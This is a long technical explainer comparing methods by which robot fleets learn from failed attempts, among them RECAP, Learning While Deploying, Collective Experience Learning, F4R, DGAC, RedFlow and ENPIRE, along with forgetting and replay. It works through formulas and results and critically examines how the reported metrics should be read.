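A team can train each repair into the large model that all its robots run, instead of adding a small network for every weak step. A fleet (a group of robots that share a policy and pool their recordings) suits this approach because rare failures occur often across many robots. If a robot makes 100 attempts a day, a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts occurs about every ten days. In a fleet of 96 such robots, it occurs nearly ten times a day.

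It is less obvious what the model should learn from a failed attempt. Suppose a robot packing a phone into its box places the manual, cable, charger, case and phone correctly, then knocks the lid onto the table. Copying the whole recording would teach the robot to knock lids over, but discarding it would waste five good placements and the evidence of what went wrong with the lid. Three recent systems handle this differently. RECAP labels every moment of the recording as good or bad, Learning While Deploying uses the recording to train a critic, and Collective Experience Learning uses it to find successful attempts worth copying.

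### RECAP: labelling every moment

RECAP, short for RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies, is the method that trained the shirt-folding robot. Amin and colleagues introduced it in November 2025. A person judges only whether each attempt succeeded. Because the reward is −1 for every time step, plus a large penalty for failing, the rewards from any moment onwards in a successful attempt add up to minus the number of steps remaining. A value function with a 670-million-parameter backbone learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. RECAP then calculates the advantage over the next 50 steps, which is one second of movement:

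A = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function expects a T-shirt to take another 4,000 steps, or 80 seconds, so V(now) is −4,000. One second later, there are three possibilities:

- It expects 3,950 more steps. The advantage is −50 − 3,950 + 4,000 = 0, so the robot is on schedule.
- It expects 3,900 more steps. The advantage is +50, so the robot has gained a second.
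- The shirt has slipped and it expects 4,500 more steps. The advantage is −550, so the robot has lost 11 seconds.

These numbers are invented, and RECAP also divides the values by the length of the longest attempt so that different tasks share a scale. In the phone-packing run, the value should rise with each correct placement and drop sharply when the lid falls. The good placements can therefore have a positive advantage even though the run failed.

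If the advantage is above a threshold, training adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to reproduce the recorded action in both cases, and the negative examples help it distinguish the two kinds of action. After deployment, it usually receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

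The team usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own recorded data counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, it used only 10%, because the policy already succeeded most of the time but worked slowly. A stricter threshold picks out the fastest movements.

A small example shows how much the label can change. Suppose the robot grips a shirt by the shoulders half the time and by the hem half the time, and 80% of shoulder grips but only 20% of hem grips earn a positive label. Among the positive examples, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% are shoulder grips, so a policy that always receives the positive label should choose the shoulders 80% of the time. RECAP can push further with an exponent β:

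π_new(a) ∝ π(a) × [π(a | positive) / π(a)]^β

Here π(a) is how often the policy chooses action a without a label. Training omits the label from 30% of examples so that the model also learns π(a). With β = 1, the formula gives the 80% above, and with β = 2 it gives 94%. Large values of β can make the movements too aggressive, so Amin and colleagues rely mainly on the threshold and use β = 1 by default.

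They also tried two established alternatives on the same T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression copies actions in proportion to how good they look, so it largely ignores the bad ones. It reached a reasonable success rate, but the robots worked more slowly. Proximal policy optimization directly adjusts the probability of each action. It performed poorly because it needed tight limits to keep training stable. Both methods had much lower throughput than RECAP.

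RECAP always labels human corrections as positive, which assumes that the corrections are good. The results from Teegavarapu and colleagues give reason to doubt that assumption.

### What RECAP repaired, and at what cost

The collar experiment shows that practice alone can remove a specific fault, since the robot reached 97% success without corrections or new demonstrations. Each of the two rounds had 600 attempts of up to 200 seconds, which is at most about 33 hours of robot time. A fleet can supply that much time, but it is a lot to spend on a single fault. The test used one shirt in one starting position, and the robot already folded the collar correctly some of the time at the start, so it had successes to learn from.

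Boxes needed more data. Each round included 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an operator could intervene. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so a team that measured only throughput might have given up after the first 960 attempts.

Each round retrains the policy and the value function from the pretrained model, using all the data collected for the task so far. Amin and colleagues found that this helped to prevent drift, in which a model that keeps training on its own output gradually gets worse at what it originally did well. A training mistake in one round does not carry over to the next round's parameters, although the recordings it produced stay in the data. They think continuing from the latest version might also work.

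In the conference version of July 2026, Amin and colleagues describe fine-tuning a shared pretrained model into a separate specialist for each task. What the laundry robots learn in practice is therefore not passed on to the espresso robot.

### Learning While Deploying: a critic for the whole fleet

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li et al., May 2026) described a system that trains one policy on eight tasks at once. It ran on 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot. Four tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four were brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box, and each usually took three to five minutes.

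The reward is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. A critic Q scores chunks of 30 actions, which last one second, and learns to match this target:

target = r + γ³⁰ × V_τ(s′)

where r is the reward during the chunk, s′ is the situation after it, and γ = 0.9999 slightly reduces the value of later rewards. At 30 actions a second, a success three minutes away is worth 0.58 and one five minutes away is worth 0.41, so the critic prefers faster routes even though the reward ignores speed.

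An ordinary value function predicts a single average, but here a second network predicts the distribution of scores that the critic gives to the recorded actions in a situation. V_τ is a quantile of that distribution, the score that a fraction τ of the actions do not exceed. If robots have been in much the same situation ten times, and the critic scores seven of their actions 0.2 and the other three 0.9, the average is 0.41. V_τ is 0.2 for τ = 0.6 and 0.9 for τ = 0.9.

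An average estimates how well the robot usually does from its current state, while a high quantile estimates how well it does if it picks one of the better recorded actions. The difference matters for a pooled dataset because a good technique may appear in only a few recordings. Using recorded actions also stops the critic from basing its targets on high scores for movements that no robot has tried.

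A high quantile can also reflect an error in the critic, so the system lowers τ when the distribution is spread out:

τ = τ_base − 0.3 × (normalised entropy)

The entropy runs from 0, when the network assigns all the probability to one score, to 1, when it assigns every score equal probability. Wang and colleagues set τ_base to 0.6 for training on old data and 0.9 for training on new data from the robots. When they replaced the distribution with a more conventional single-number estimate, the final score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

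### Turning the critic's scores into better actions

The policy update aims for

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy trained on demonstrations and λ sets how strongly the scores count. Take two grips that π_ref chooses equally often, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. With the reported setting of λ = 2, the formula makes the better grip exp(0.6 / 2) = 1.35 times as likely as the other, so its share rises from 50% to 57%. That is a small shift, but a three-minute task involves about 180 such choices.

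The policy generates each action by refining random noise over several steps, which makes it hard to train directly toward this target. The critic's slope shows which small change to the finished action would raise its score, but tracing the slope back through every refinement step is slow and unstable. The system instead uses adjoint matching, which converts the slope into a separate training target for each step.

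In the phone-packing example, the failed run would get a reward of 0, and the critic would learn that a badly tilted lid tends to end in failure. To train the current policy, the method would return to the recorded situation, generate an action with the frozen policy, and use the critic's slope to move the current policy toward a better action. It would never train the policy to copy the movement that knocked the lid over.

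This approach can also use deliberate failures. Before the robots began practising, the team trained the model on 652.5 hours of recordings, about a third of them unsuccessful. Most of the unsuccessful recordings were "play" data, in which people steered robots into difficult situations to explore how things go wrong.

Then the robots worked for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new data, including some human interventions. Half of each training batch came from the new data and half from the old. Every 50 training steps, the system sent new weights to the robots, which loaded them between attempts. To limit the changes, this stage updated only the part of the policy that generates movements.

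| Training | Four long tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, reimplemented | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, old data only | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after four hours of practice | 0.91 | 0.95 |

About half of the improvement on the long tasks came from better use of old recordings, before the robots began to practise. The full method also cut the average time for a long task by 23.75 seconds compared with demonstrations alone.

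The long-task scores average how well the robot did each step, so they are not success rates. Evaluators gave each step 1 point if the robot did it well, 0.5 if it was slightly imperfect or needed one retry, and 0 if it failed. In a six-step task, a robot that does one step slightly imperfectly in every run scores 0.92, the same as a robot that fails one step in every second run, even though the first always completes the task and the second may fail it half the time.

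The comparison with RECAP is also rough. Wang and colleagues reimplemented it, trained it on all eight tasks together and used a single advantage threshold, whereas the original sets one for each task. Their version of RECAP had two rounds of about 60 robot-hours, more new data than their own method had, but it did not train on the 316 hours of older attempts and play. The result therefore reflects differences in data as well as in method.

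### Collective Experience Learning: failures as search queries

The third system comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), which proposes that robots learn by copying each other's successes and use failures only to decide which successes to copy most. The system has no value function or critic. The paper calls the general approach Collective Experience Learning.

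They first trained a policy for each task on demonstrations and then on human corrections with HG-DAgger. After that, people stopped supplying actions, and the robots repeated this loop:

1. A robot attempts the task, and an operator marks the attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A success goes into a shared store.
3. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the end.
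4. It searches every stored success for the stretch that looks most like those three seconds, comparing both camera images and joint positions. The successful robot may have taken up to twice as long over the same movement.
5. It keeps the ten closest matches and adds a second of recording before and after each.
6. Training continues on the stored successes, but picks actions from the matched stretches more often.

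In the phone-packing run, the search would find ten times when robots held the lid in a similar position and got it onto the box. The policy would then train more on lids and less on manuals.

Each chunk of recorded actions has a weight w, which sets how often training picks it. After each failure that produces a match, the weight changes:

w ← 0.88 w + (fraction of the chunk inside a matched stretch)

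A new chunk starts with a weight of 0.5. If the next failure matches all of it, the weight rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44. If not, the weight falls to 0.44, so a matched chunk is more than three times as likely to appear in training as an unmatched one. An unmatched chunk loses half its weight after five or six failures. Training therefore follows current problems closely, but spends little time on old recordings of steps that no longer fail.

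The search also assumes that the cause of a failure lies near the end of the failed attempt. It would presumably do badly with the espresso robot, where a bad grasp causes trouble only at the insertion. Searching with the last three seconds would retrieve examples of good insertions rather than the good grasps the robot needs. RECAP and Learning While Deploying can in principle trace the problem back to the grasp if their value estimates are accurate enough.

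The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials, on two robots that had not contributed any training data:

| Task | Robots collecting data | Starting policy | After learning from the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

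These rates count only complete successes, so they are easier to interpret than the half-credit scores for making tea. On average, the robots also did better than six people who operated the same machines by remote control. The people packed a phone successfully in 75% of trials, with individual rates from 25% to 95%. A policy that only copied typical human operation would probably have struggled to reach 98%.

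The search seems essential. The phone-packing policy initially succeeded 79.2% of the time. With 16 robots, its success rate rose to 86.7% with the search, but fell to 64.2% when training sampled all successes equally.

Other settings also had large effects. Leaving out the extra second on either side of each match reduced success to 57.5%, and lowering the 0.88 in the weight formula to 0.8 reduced it to 70.8%. Either the method needs careful tuning, or results vary a lot between training runs. Repeating the same run several times would show which explanation is right.

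### More robots, or more data?

*Learning from Fleet Experience* also contains the most direct test of fleet size. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also produced more data. For packing a phone, the results were:

| Robots collecting data | Success rate | Failures in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.2% | 25 |
| 4 | 50.8% | 59 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 35 |
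| 16 | 86.7% | 16 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 9 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 |

With four or eight robots, practice made the policy worse. The smallest fleet tested ended below the starting policy on all five tasks, although on two of them the gap was only two or three trials. The researchers suggest that small fleets do not collect enough varied successes to match the failures. It may also matter that the policy trains only on its own recent successes, without the original demonstrations or a frozen reference policy to limit how far it changes. In either case, a team with a handful of robots should not expect a smaller version of the 96-robot result.

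The experiment cannot separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more data. Eight robots working twelve times as long might do as well as 96, or they might not, because 96 robots vary more among themselves in their joints, cameras and workstations.

The earlier stage with human corrections suggests that this variety matters. For the stool, the policy trained on demonstrations succeeded in 63.3% of trials. After corrections on a single robot, it succeeded in 1.7% of trials on the two test robots, probably because it had adapted to that one robot, its surroundings and its operator. Corrections on four robots raised success to 80.0%.

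Larger fleets did not keep improving the results from corrections, though. Stool assembly stayed at 80.0% with eight robots and fell to 63.3% with 16, and phone charging was 59.2% with both four and eight robots. One explanation the researchers offer is that people can watch and correct only a limited number of robots well.

Robots that share a policy still perform differently. In the 96-robot run, some robots succeeded in most of their attempts while others mostly failed. This suggests checking the weak robots' hardware and workstations before collecting more data.

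Fleet data can also replace human effort without reducing the total amount of practice. In a test reported in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one robot using RLT, the small add-on method, reached 85.0% at packing a phone after about 40 attempts, with a person in control for roughly 40% of the time. Sixteen robots reached 86.7% without corrections, but at the average pace of the 96-robot run, they would have made about 1,600 attempts.

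In the same tests, RECAP scored 75.0% on packing a phone, below the starting policy. But this was another reimplementation, with one round of training instead of several and only 458 new recordings, compared with 9,834 attempts in the 96-robot run. It also started from a model that had not been trained on advantage labels, while Amin and colleagues use them throughout pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of data. Neither reimplementation shows how its original would have performed.

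### Batch and continuous updates

RECAP updates the model in batches. The robots collect a few hundred attempts, the team retrains the model, and the robots receive the new version. The two AgiBot systems train while the robots work, without separate collection rounds.

| | RECAP | Learning While Deploying | Collective Experience Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per fine-tuned model | One | Eight | One |
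| Use of a failed run | Copies it, with a label on each moment | Trains the critic | Finds successes to copy |
| New weights | After each round | Every 50 training steps | Every 500 training steps |
| Protection against drift | Restarts from the pretrained model | Frozen reference policy and old data | No old demonstrations or frozen reference |

Continuous updating lets the fleet respond to a change on the same day. In an eight-hour test of the Learning While Deploying system, a finished attempt typically became available for training after 41 seconds, and new weights reached a robot 38 seconds after release. Updating in batches is simpler and leaves time to test each version before the robots use it. Amin and colleagues say they chose batches for convenience and regard continuous training as a promising next step.

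In the phone-packing tests with 16 robots, a moderate update interval worked best. Sending new weights every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500. With very frequent updates, each version may collect too little experience before the next one replaces it. Learning While Deploying worked well with updates every 50 steps, so the best interval probably depends on the method.

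No direct test shows that updating a model continuously works better than updating it in batches. Learning While Deploying improved from 0.79 to 0.91 on long tasks during its four hours of practice, but the new data might have helped nearly as much in one batch. A fair test would compare continuous and batch updates using the same 60 robot-hours of data. Ai and colleagues found only a modest benefit from updating the policy between rounds of human corrections.

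Continuous training also has to allow for broken robots. During the 96-robot run, which lasted just under seven hours excluding the lunch break, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. Most of the 30 recorded incidents began with computers or the network, and nine with hardware such as joints, batteries and sensors. In one case, a computer ran out of memory and stopped four robots.

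The system restarted each failed robot's software while the others carried on, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of its total robot time to faults. The researchers estimated from the recorded timings that the robots would have completed 86% as many attempts as they did if every fault had stopped the whole fleet for five minutes. They would have completed only 33% as many if every update had waited for each robot to finish an attempt, mainly because one robot's unusually long pause would have held up all the others.

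Because the policy runs on remote servers, an action it computed before the fault may reach the robot after a restart, when the arm is somewhere else. The robot would then make a movement meant for a different position, and the recording would pair that movement with the wrong images. Neither error would trigger a warning. The system therefore gives each restarted program a new identity and discards any action addressed to the old one.

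### The work that people still do

All three systems need people to judge whether each attempt succeeded and to reset the scene. RECAP and Learning While Deploying also use human interventions during practice, although RECAP did not need them for T-shirts and the collar. Collective Experience Learning needs interventions only to build its starting policy.

Labeling and resetting take a lot of human work in a large fleet. The 96 robots completed about 24 attempts a minute. If labeling and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, they would keep 12 people busy all day. On average, only 65 of the robots were moving at any time. Faults explain little of this idle time, so most of it presumably went on resets and other pauses between attempts.

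Because of these needs, the three projects resemble ordinary service less than the word "deployment" suggests. Physical Intelligence collected its box data at a factory, but the 96 robots worked at a single site, where operators reset the scene and watched for danger. A customer at home resets the laundry task by wearing the folded shirt, but is unlikely to record whether every fold was good.

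## Turning recorded failures into fixes automatically

A small team can't count on 96 robots to find the right movement by chance, and it may not have people free to demonstrate it. It does have recordings of failures. A recording of a gripper knocking over a cup shows what the robot did wrong, but not what it should have done. Several recent methods work that out with few or no new human demonstrations. They rebuild the scene in simulation, calculate a better action from other recordings, or let AI agents rewrite the robot's software.

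### Rebuilding the failed scene

F4R, the system that Yu and colleagues built to diagnose failures from video, also repairs them:

1. Diagnose the failure, for example as a drawer at an unusual angle.
2. Rebuild the scene. A person films the workspace once with a phone, and the robot photographs each object with its wrist camera. Software turns the images into a simulation with solid, movable objects.
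3. Run the old policy in the rebuilt scene. If it succeeds more than 70% of the time, the scene doesn't reproduce the failure, and F4R diagnoses it again. After three rejections, it ignores the diagnosis and varies the scene broadly.
4. Make many variations of the scene. F4R changes the conditions that the diagnosis blamed and leaves the rest much as they were.
5. Generate demonstrations. A program called MimicGen cuts the real robot's past successes into segments, such as the approach to a cup, and shifts each segment to fit the new positions. F4R keeps only the results that succeed in simulation.
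6. Train the policy on these simulated successes and the original real demonstrations.
7. Practise by reinforcement learning in 256 simulated scenes at once, with a reward only for completing the task.

The robot then goes back to work, and its next failures start another round. In the tests, MimicGen began with 22 to 28 successful runs per task, and F4R ended with 380 to 450 simulated ones.

Yu and colleagues repaired a VLA on four tasks: putting fruit in a basket, putting a cup on a coaster, stacking bowls, and putting a block in a drawer and closing it. They ran 20 real trials of each method per task under familiar conditions and 20 under conditions that had caused failures. They mainly compared F4R with an hour of human demonstrations aimed at the same failures. F4R also took an hour, with 50 minutes for rebuilding the scene and 10 for collecting simulated data.

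| Method | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| Targeted human demonstrations | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| Simulation with broad variation | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| F4R | 93.75% | 90.0% |

Under unfamiliar conditions, F4R succeeded in 72 of 80 trials, compared with 57 for human demonstrations, a lead of 18.75 percentage points. The broad variation method used the same training and the same amount of simulation as F4R but scored lower, which suggests that the diagnosis helped. The clearest repair was on the drawer task, where the original policy never succeeded when the drawer faced an unusual direction and the repaired one succeeded in 17 of 20 trials.

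In the "unfamiliar" trials, the objects were turned 30 to 60 degrees from their usual direction, compared with at most 30 degrees in the familiar trials. These conditions were new to the original policy, but F4R had trained on simulated versions of them. The 90% therefore measures how well F4R fixes a known failure, not how well the robot handles unexpected ones. The hour also excludes training, which took 10 to 14 hours for F4R and 15 for the human demonstrations.

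Most of the improvement came from the generated demonstrations. Without reinforcement learning, the repaired policy succeeded 83.75% of the time under unfamiliar conditions. With reinforcement learning but no generated demonstrations, the success rate was only 32.5%, because the original policy rarely succeeded by chance, which left little to learn from.

A second round of updates can matter as much as the first. In one test with two tasks, success with the fruit rose from 65% to 100% after the first round and was 95% after the second, while success with the cup fell from 60% to 50% and then rose to 90%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the first update exposed or introduced failures that its training scenes didn't cover. If they ran their usual 20 trials, the fall was two trials and may have been chance, but either way the first round didn't fix the cup task. In a separate test of three rounds,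 success at bowl stacking rose from 30% to 80%, 90% and then 95%, as F4R dealt with the order of the bowls, their placement and the lighting.

### Choosing what to simulate

A single failure can be varied endlessly, and some variations teach the robot much more than others. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) looks for the most useful variations. The robot plans with a skill effect model, which predicts what will be true after an action, for example that a can will be inside a box. It detects a failure when the result differs from the prediction.

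Fail2Progress first tests whether simulation can help by rebuilding the scene from simple shapes and repeating the failed action there. If the simulated result matches the real one, the simulator is right and the robot's model is wrong, so simulated data should correct the model. If the results differ, the simulator is wrong about this action and training in it could teach the robot the wrong lesson, so Fail2Progress doesn't try to repair that failure.

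It then searches for 20 scenes in which the objects are related as they were before the failure, and for actions whose results the model is unsure about. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the predicted probability of each outcome. If the model gives an action a 50% chance of putting the can in the box, H is 0.69. If it gives a 95% chance, H is 0.20, so trying that action would probably teach it less. The search adjusts all 20 scenes together and pushes them apart, so that they don't end up nearly identical.

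Training on these 20 examples raised success at a simulated table-tidying task from 11% to 86%. Adding 2,000 untargeted examples instead raised it only to 16%, and letting the robot replan after each failure, without changing its model, raised it to 24%. The gain would presumably be smaller for a model that already worked most of the time. On a real robot, the repaired model succeeded about 80% of the time, in ten trials for each number of objects. Success fell when the researchers added noise to the 3D sensor data.

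An AI agent can also write the recovery itself. *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to group failed attempts that stop at the same step for the same apparent reason. One group could be attempts in which a two-armed robot can't pick something up because both hands are full, whatever it is holding. For each group, the agent writes two programs. The first finds the moment when the failure appears in a recording, and an earlier moment when the robot could still have avoided it. The second carries out the recovery. The system accepts a recovery program only if it works on at least 70% of a set of failures that the agent didn't use to develop it.

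RoboCoEvo then makes copies of each failure, shifting the robot's base, its joints or the objects while keeping the failure the same, and runs the recovery program from every copy. The policy trains on the successful recoveries and an equal share of original demonstrations, so that it can eventually recover without the agent. In the next round, the agent studies what the new policy still gets wrong.

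Success rose over successive rounds on three simulated benchmarks. But the programs read object positions directly from the simulator, and they can restart from a saved failure as often as necessary. A real robot can do neither, so it would probably first need a rebuilt scene like F4R's.

### Calculating the action the robot should have taken

Two other methods skip the simulator. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, use a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts how the scene will look after an action. They train it on videos of people handling objects, along with a policy and a value function. Human videos contain few robot mistakes, so the dynamics model and value function then train on the robot's own attempts too. Their method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), takes a moment from a failed run and does the following:

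1. Search past successes for moments with a similar value, and pick the one that looks most alike. If nothing is close enough, skip this failure.
2. Generate several candidate actions by blending what the policy would do now with what it would do in the successful situation.
3. Predict the result of each candidate with the dynamics model.
4. Score the results with the value function and keep the best action as a training example.

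The blend in step 2 is

v = v_now + w (v_success − v_now)

where v_now and v_success are the directions in which the policy would refine an action in the two situations, and w is a random number between 0.1 and 1. A small w stays close to the policy's own habits, which may repeat the mistake. A large w comes close to copying the successful run, which may not suit the present position of the cup. Trying several values lets the dynamics model and the value function choose between them.

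The full system succeeded 81% of the time across seven real tasks on two kinds of robot, compared with 40% for a policy that only copied the same demonstrations. Some of that difference comes from the human videos and ordinary practice. A fairer test of the corrections used five tasks and kept the models and recordings the same. DGAC reached 85.3%, while training on imagined runs of the policy reached 70.7%. The imagined runs probably repeated many of the policy's mistakes.

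DGAC also improved π0.5, a policy trained on robot data instead of human videos. The project's web page, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (2026), reports a rise from 62.7% to 88.0%. RECAP reached 68.0% from the same starting point, but without the human corrections it normally uses.

*RedFlow* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches other runs for a moment when the robot was in a similar position and did better, without predicting any results. Collective Experience Learning searches across a fleet in a similar way, but it shows the policy the successful examples more often, while RedFlow changes the action the policy should learn at the point of failure.

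RedFlow groups action chunks by the robot's joint positions and by how far the task has progressed, which a separate model estimates from the video. Each chunk then gets a score:

score = (progress soon after) − (progress shortly before) ± b

The last term is +b if the whole run succeeded and −b if it failed. For a poor chunk, RedFlow averages the good chunks in the same group, weighting higher-scoring ones more heavily. Training moves the policy towards that average and away from the poor chunk.

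The score can mislabel good actions. In most of the simulated tests, b was 0.15, so a reach that raised progress from 0.20 to 0.30 would score 0.25 in a successful run and −0.05 in a failed one. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but removing the last term lowered average success in simulation from 68.2% to 62.2%.

On a real two-armed robot, RedFlow raised the average success rate from 56.7% to 74.7%, using 100 to 200 recorded attempts per task. Advantage-weighted regression, which does not supply replacements for bad actions, averaged 64.0%. Most of RedFlow's gain came from folding clothes, where successes rose from 36 to 67 in 100 trials. Successes at sweeping up blocks rose from 63 to 73, which could be due to chance.

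Only 11.6% of the poor chunks in simulation received a replacement, because the others had no matching good chunk. For those, RedFlow could only discourage the bad action, which is a weak form of repair. With discouragement but no replacements, success on three groups of simulated tasks averaged 63.5%, compared with 72.5% for the full method and 65.7% with neither. The retry method FAR was also weak when it only discouraged bad actions.

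The matching also ignores where the objects are and whether the gripper is touching them. Two robots may hold their arms in the same position at the same stage of a task, even though one robot's cup is upright and the other's has tipped over. A good action for the upright cup could then become the training target for the tipped one.

### Coding agents on real robots

All these methods keep the training procedure fixed. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets AI coding agents change the procedure as well. The project, by NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, ran on up to eight workstations, each with two robot arms and its own agent. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card and cutting a zip tie.

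To set up each task, people provide a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and the agent writes programs that judge an attempt, reset the scene and keep the arms within safe limits. People assess these programs and the agent improves them. After that, the agent can't alter the judging or the resets, but it can rewrite the training code or control the robot with ordinary programs. It runs an experiment, studies the videos and logs, changes something and tries again. Agents share their code, so one can adopt another's successful idea.

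Using more robots shortened the search. Eight agents needed about two hours for the block-pushing task, while one agent needed roughly five. But the eight agents used disproportionately more computing, and each robot was idle for more of the time while the agents read one another's work.

Three agents, running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, all solved the block-pushing task in simulation by writing control programs, but two failed on the real robot. Newer models may do better, but friction and small differences between robots will still make each experiment harder to interpret.

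The headline result is a 99% success rate, which allows eight attempts at a task. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* calls the measure pass@8. To see how much the extra attempts can matter, suppose each one succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. Then

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.99

which gives p = 0.44. A robot that fails more than half its individual attempts would still score 99%. It would make about 1.3 failed attempts for every task, and if a job had three such steps, it would get all three right first time in only 8% of runs.

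ENPIRE's true first-attempt rate may be higher or lower than 44%. The 99% can't be converted into a single-attempt rate because the attempts aren't independent, since the robot sees how the last one failed and can adjust. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovery is part of being reliable, which is fair when a pin misses its hole but less reassuring when the first mistake bends the pin or cuts the wrong cable.

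### Where automatic repairs go wrong

A wrong diagnosis can lead to a fix for the wrong problem. F4R's first diagnosis matched the human one in 69 of 80 failures, and the cases it couldn't resolve on a second try involved small camera shifts or changes in lighting. If F4R mistakes a shifted camera for an awkward cup position, it will build hundreds of scenes with cups in awkward positions, and the camera will stay out of place. *Fail2Progress* has a similar weakness because it assumes the robot isn't broken and nobody else has moved the objects.

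F4R's check with the old policy catches only some of these errors. It rejects scenes that are too easy, but not scenes that are hard for the wrong reason. On one task, hanging a cup on a rack, a policy succeeded 80% of the time in reality but only 20% of the time in simulation. A rebuilt scene for that task would probably pass the check whatever had caused the real failure. Repeating the failed action and comparing the results, as Fail2Progress does, seems a better test.

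The cup rack also shows how hard contact is to simulate. A small error in friction or in the shape of a handle can change whether the cup stays up. Yu and colleagues compared the success rates of 24 policies in simulation and reality, and found a correlation of 0.76. That is enough to tell easy tasks from hard ones, but not always enough to choose between two versions of a policy. For stacking bowls, a policy with 30 demonstrations did better in simulation than one with 50, by 78% to 51%. On the real robot, the policy with 50 demonstrations did better, by 80% to 50%.

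The 90% result may therefore somewhat overstate F4R's performance. The gap between simulation and reality never exceeded 29 percentage points on the four tasks that F4R repaired. On three of the other four tasks in the comparison, it reached 34, 55 and 60 points. The tests also mainly used rigid objects, so it is unclear whether F4R could fix failures in tasks such as folding a shirt.

Keeping real demonstrations in the training data limits the damage from a poor simulator. Without them, F4R's success rate under familiar conditions fell from 93.75% to 85%. DGAC avoids hand-written physics, but its dynamics model can also be wrong. Picking the best of several predictions makes this worse, since an action can rank first only because the model overestimates how well it will work.

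A repair can also fit the rebuilt scene too closely. F4R varies only the conditions diagnosed as the cause of the failure. This makes training efficient, but the policy may learn to close one drawer at a few more angles without getting better at closing other drawers. Yu and colleagues suggest mixing in some broad variation. They haven't shown how much is enough, and too much would presumably lead to the weaker results of the broad method. A team can at least test the repaired robot on a drawer with a different handle or a stiffer slide, which the simulated variations left out.

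## Fixing one failure without losing other skills

F4R's first round of repairs made its robot better with fruit and possibly worse with cups. Any team that trains a shared model to fix one failure risks this kind of loss, which researchers call forgetting. A robot that failed at one task may be unable to do four others after the training, so the loss can easily outweigh the repair.

### Why training on a fix erases other skills

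Each training step computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights (parameters) to reduce the error on the current examples. If all those examples show a robot putting a lid on a box, the calculation doesn't measure how the change affects folding shirts, even though the robot uses the same weights for both tasks.

A hypothetical policy with two weights shows how fixing one failure can damage another skill. The policy multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and both weights start at 0.5. The old task has inputs 1 and 1, and the policy correctly outputs 1. The failing case has inputs 1 and 0 and also needs an output of 1, but gets 0.5. Training on the failing case alone raises the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 0.5, because the second input is zero. This fixes the failure, but the old task's output is now 1.5. Weights of 1 and 0 would have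 solved both cases, so the policy had room for both skills. Training didn't reach those weights because, without the old example in the data, nothing lowered the second weight.

The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer. For K tasks learned one after another, it is

BWT = 1/(K − 1) × Σ (final score on task j − score on task j just after learning it)

where the sum covers every task except the last. A negative value means that the robot forgot.

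In May 2026, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured this on a real robot. They trained the VLA π0.5 on five single-arm tasks in turn, with 500 demonstrations of each, and let training change every weight. These were the scores out of 100 after the last task:

| Task, in training order | New data only | With replay |
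|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 20 | 100 |
| Hang up a cup | 0 | 95 |
| Press a button | 20 | 100 |
| Fold a towel | 32 | 96 |
| Push a box | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 31.4 | 97.2 |

When the robot trained only on new data, the first four tasks averaged 18 at the end. The published backward transfer is −81, so they must have averaged 99 just after the robot learned them (18 − 99 = −81). Scores include partial credit, such as a quarter of the marks for moving the gripper close to the bowl, so a robot that scored 20 may never have stacked a bowl. A separate sequence of five two-armed tasks gave similar results, averaging 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it.

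### How much replay is enough

Replay mixes stored data from earlier tasks into new training. The store in this experiment held 100 recordings, equal to a fifth of the demonstrations for a single task, and divided them equally among all earlier tasks. By the time the robot learned to push the box, it had 25 recordings of each earlier task. One training batch in five came from the store, so training ran for 25% more steps to give the new task as much practice as it would have had without replay.

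Even a tiny store worked. Backward transfer was +0.25 with ten recordings in total and −8.95 with a single recording of each task, still far better than −81.

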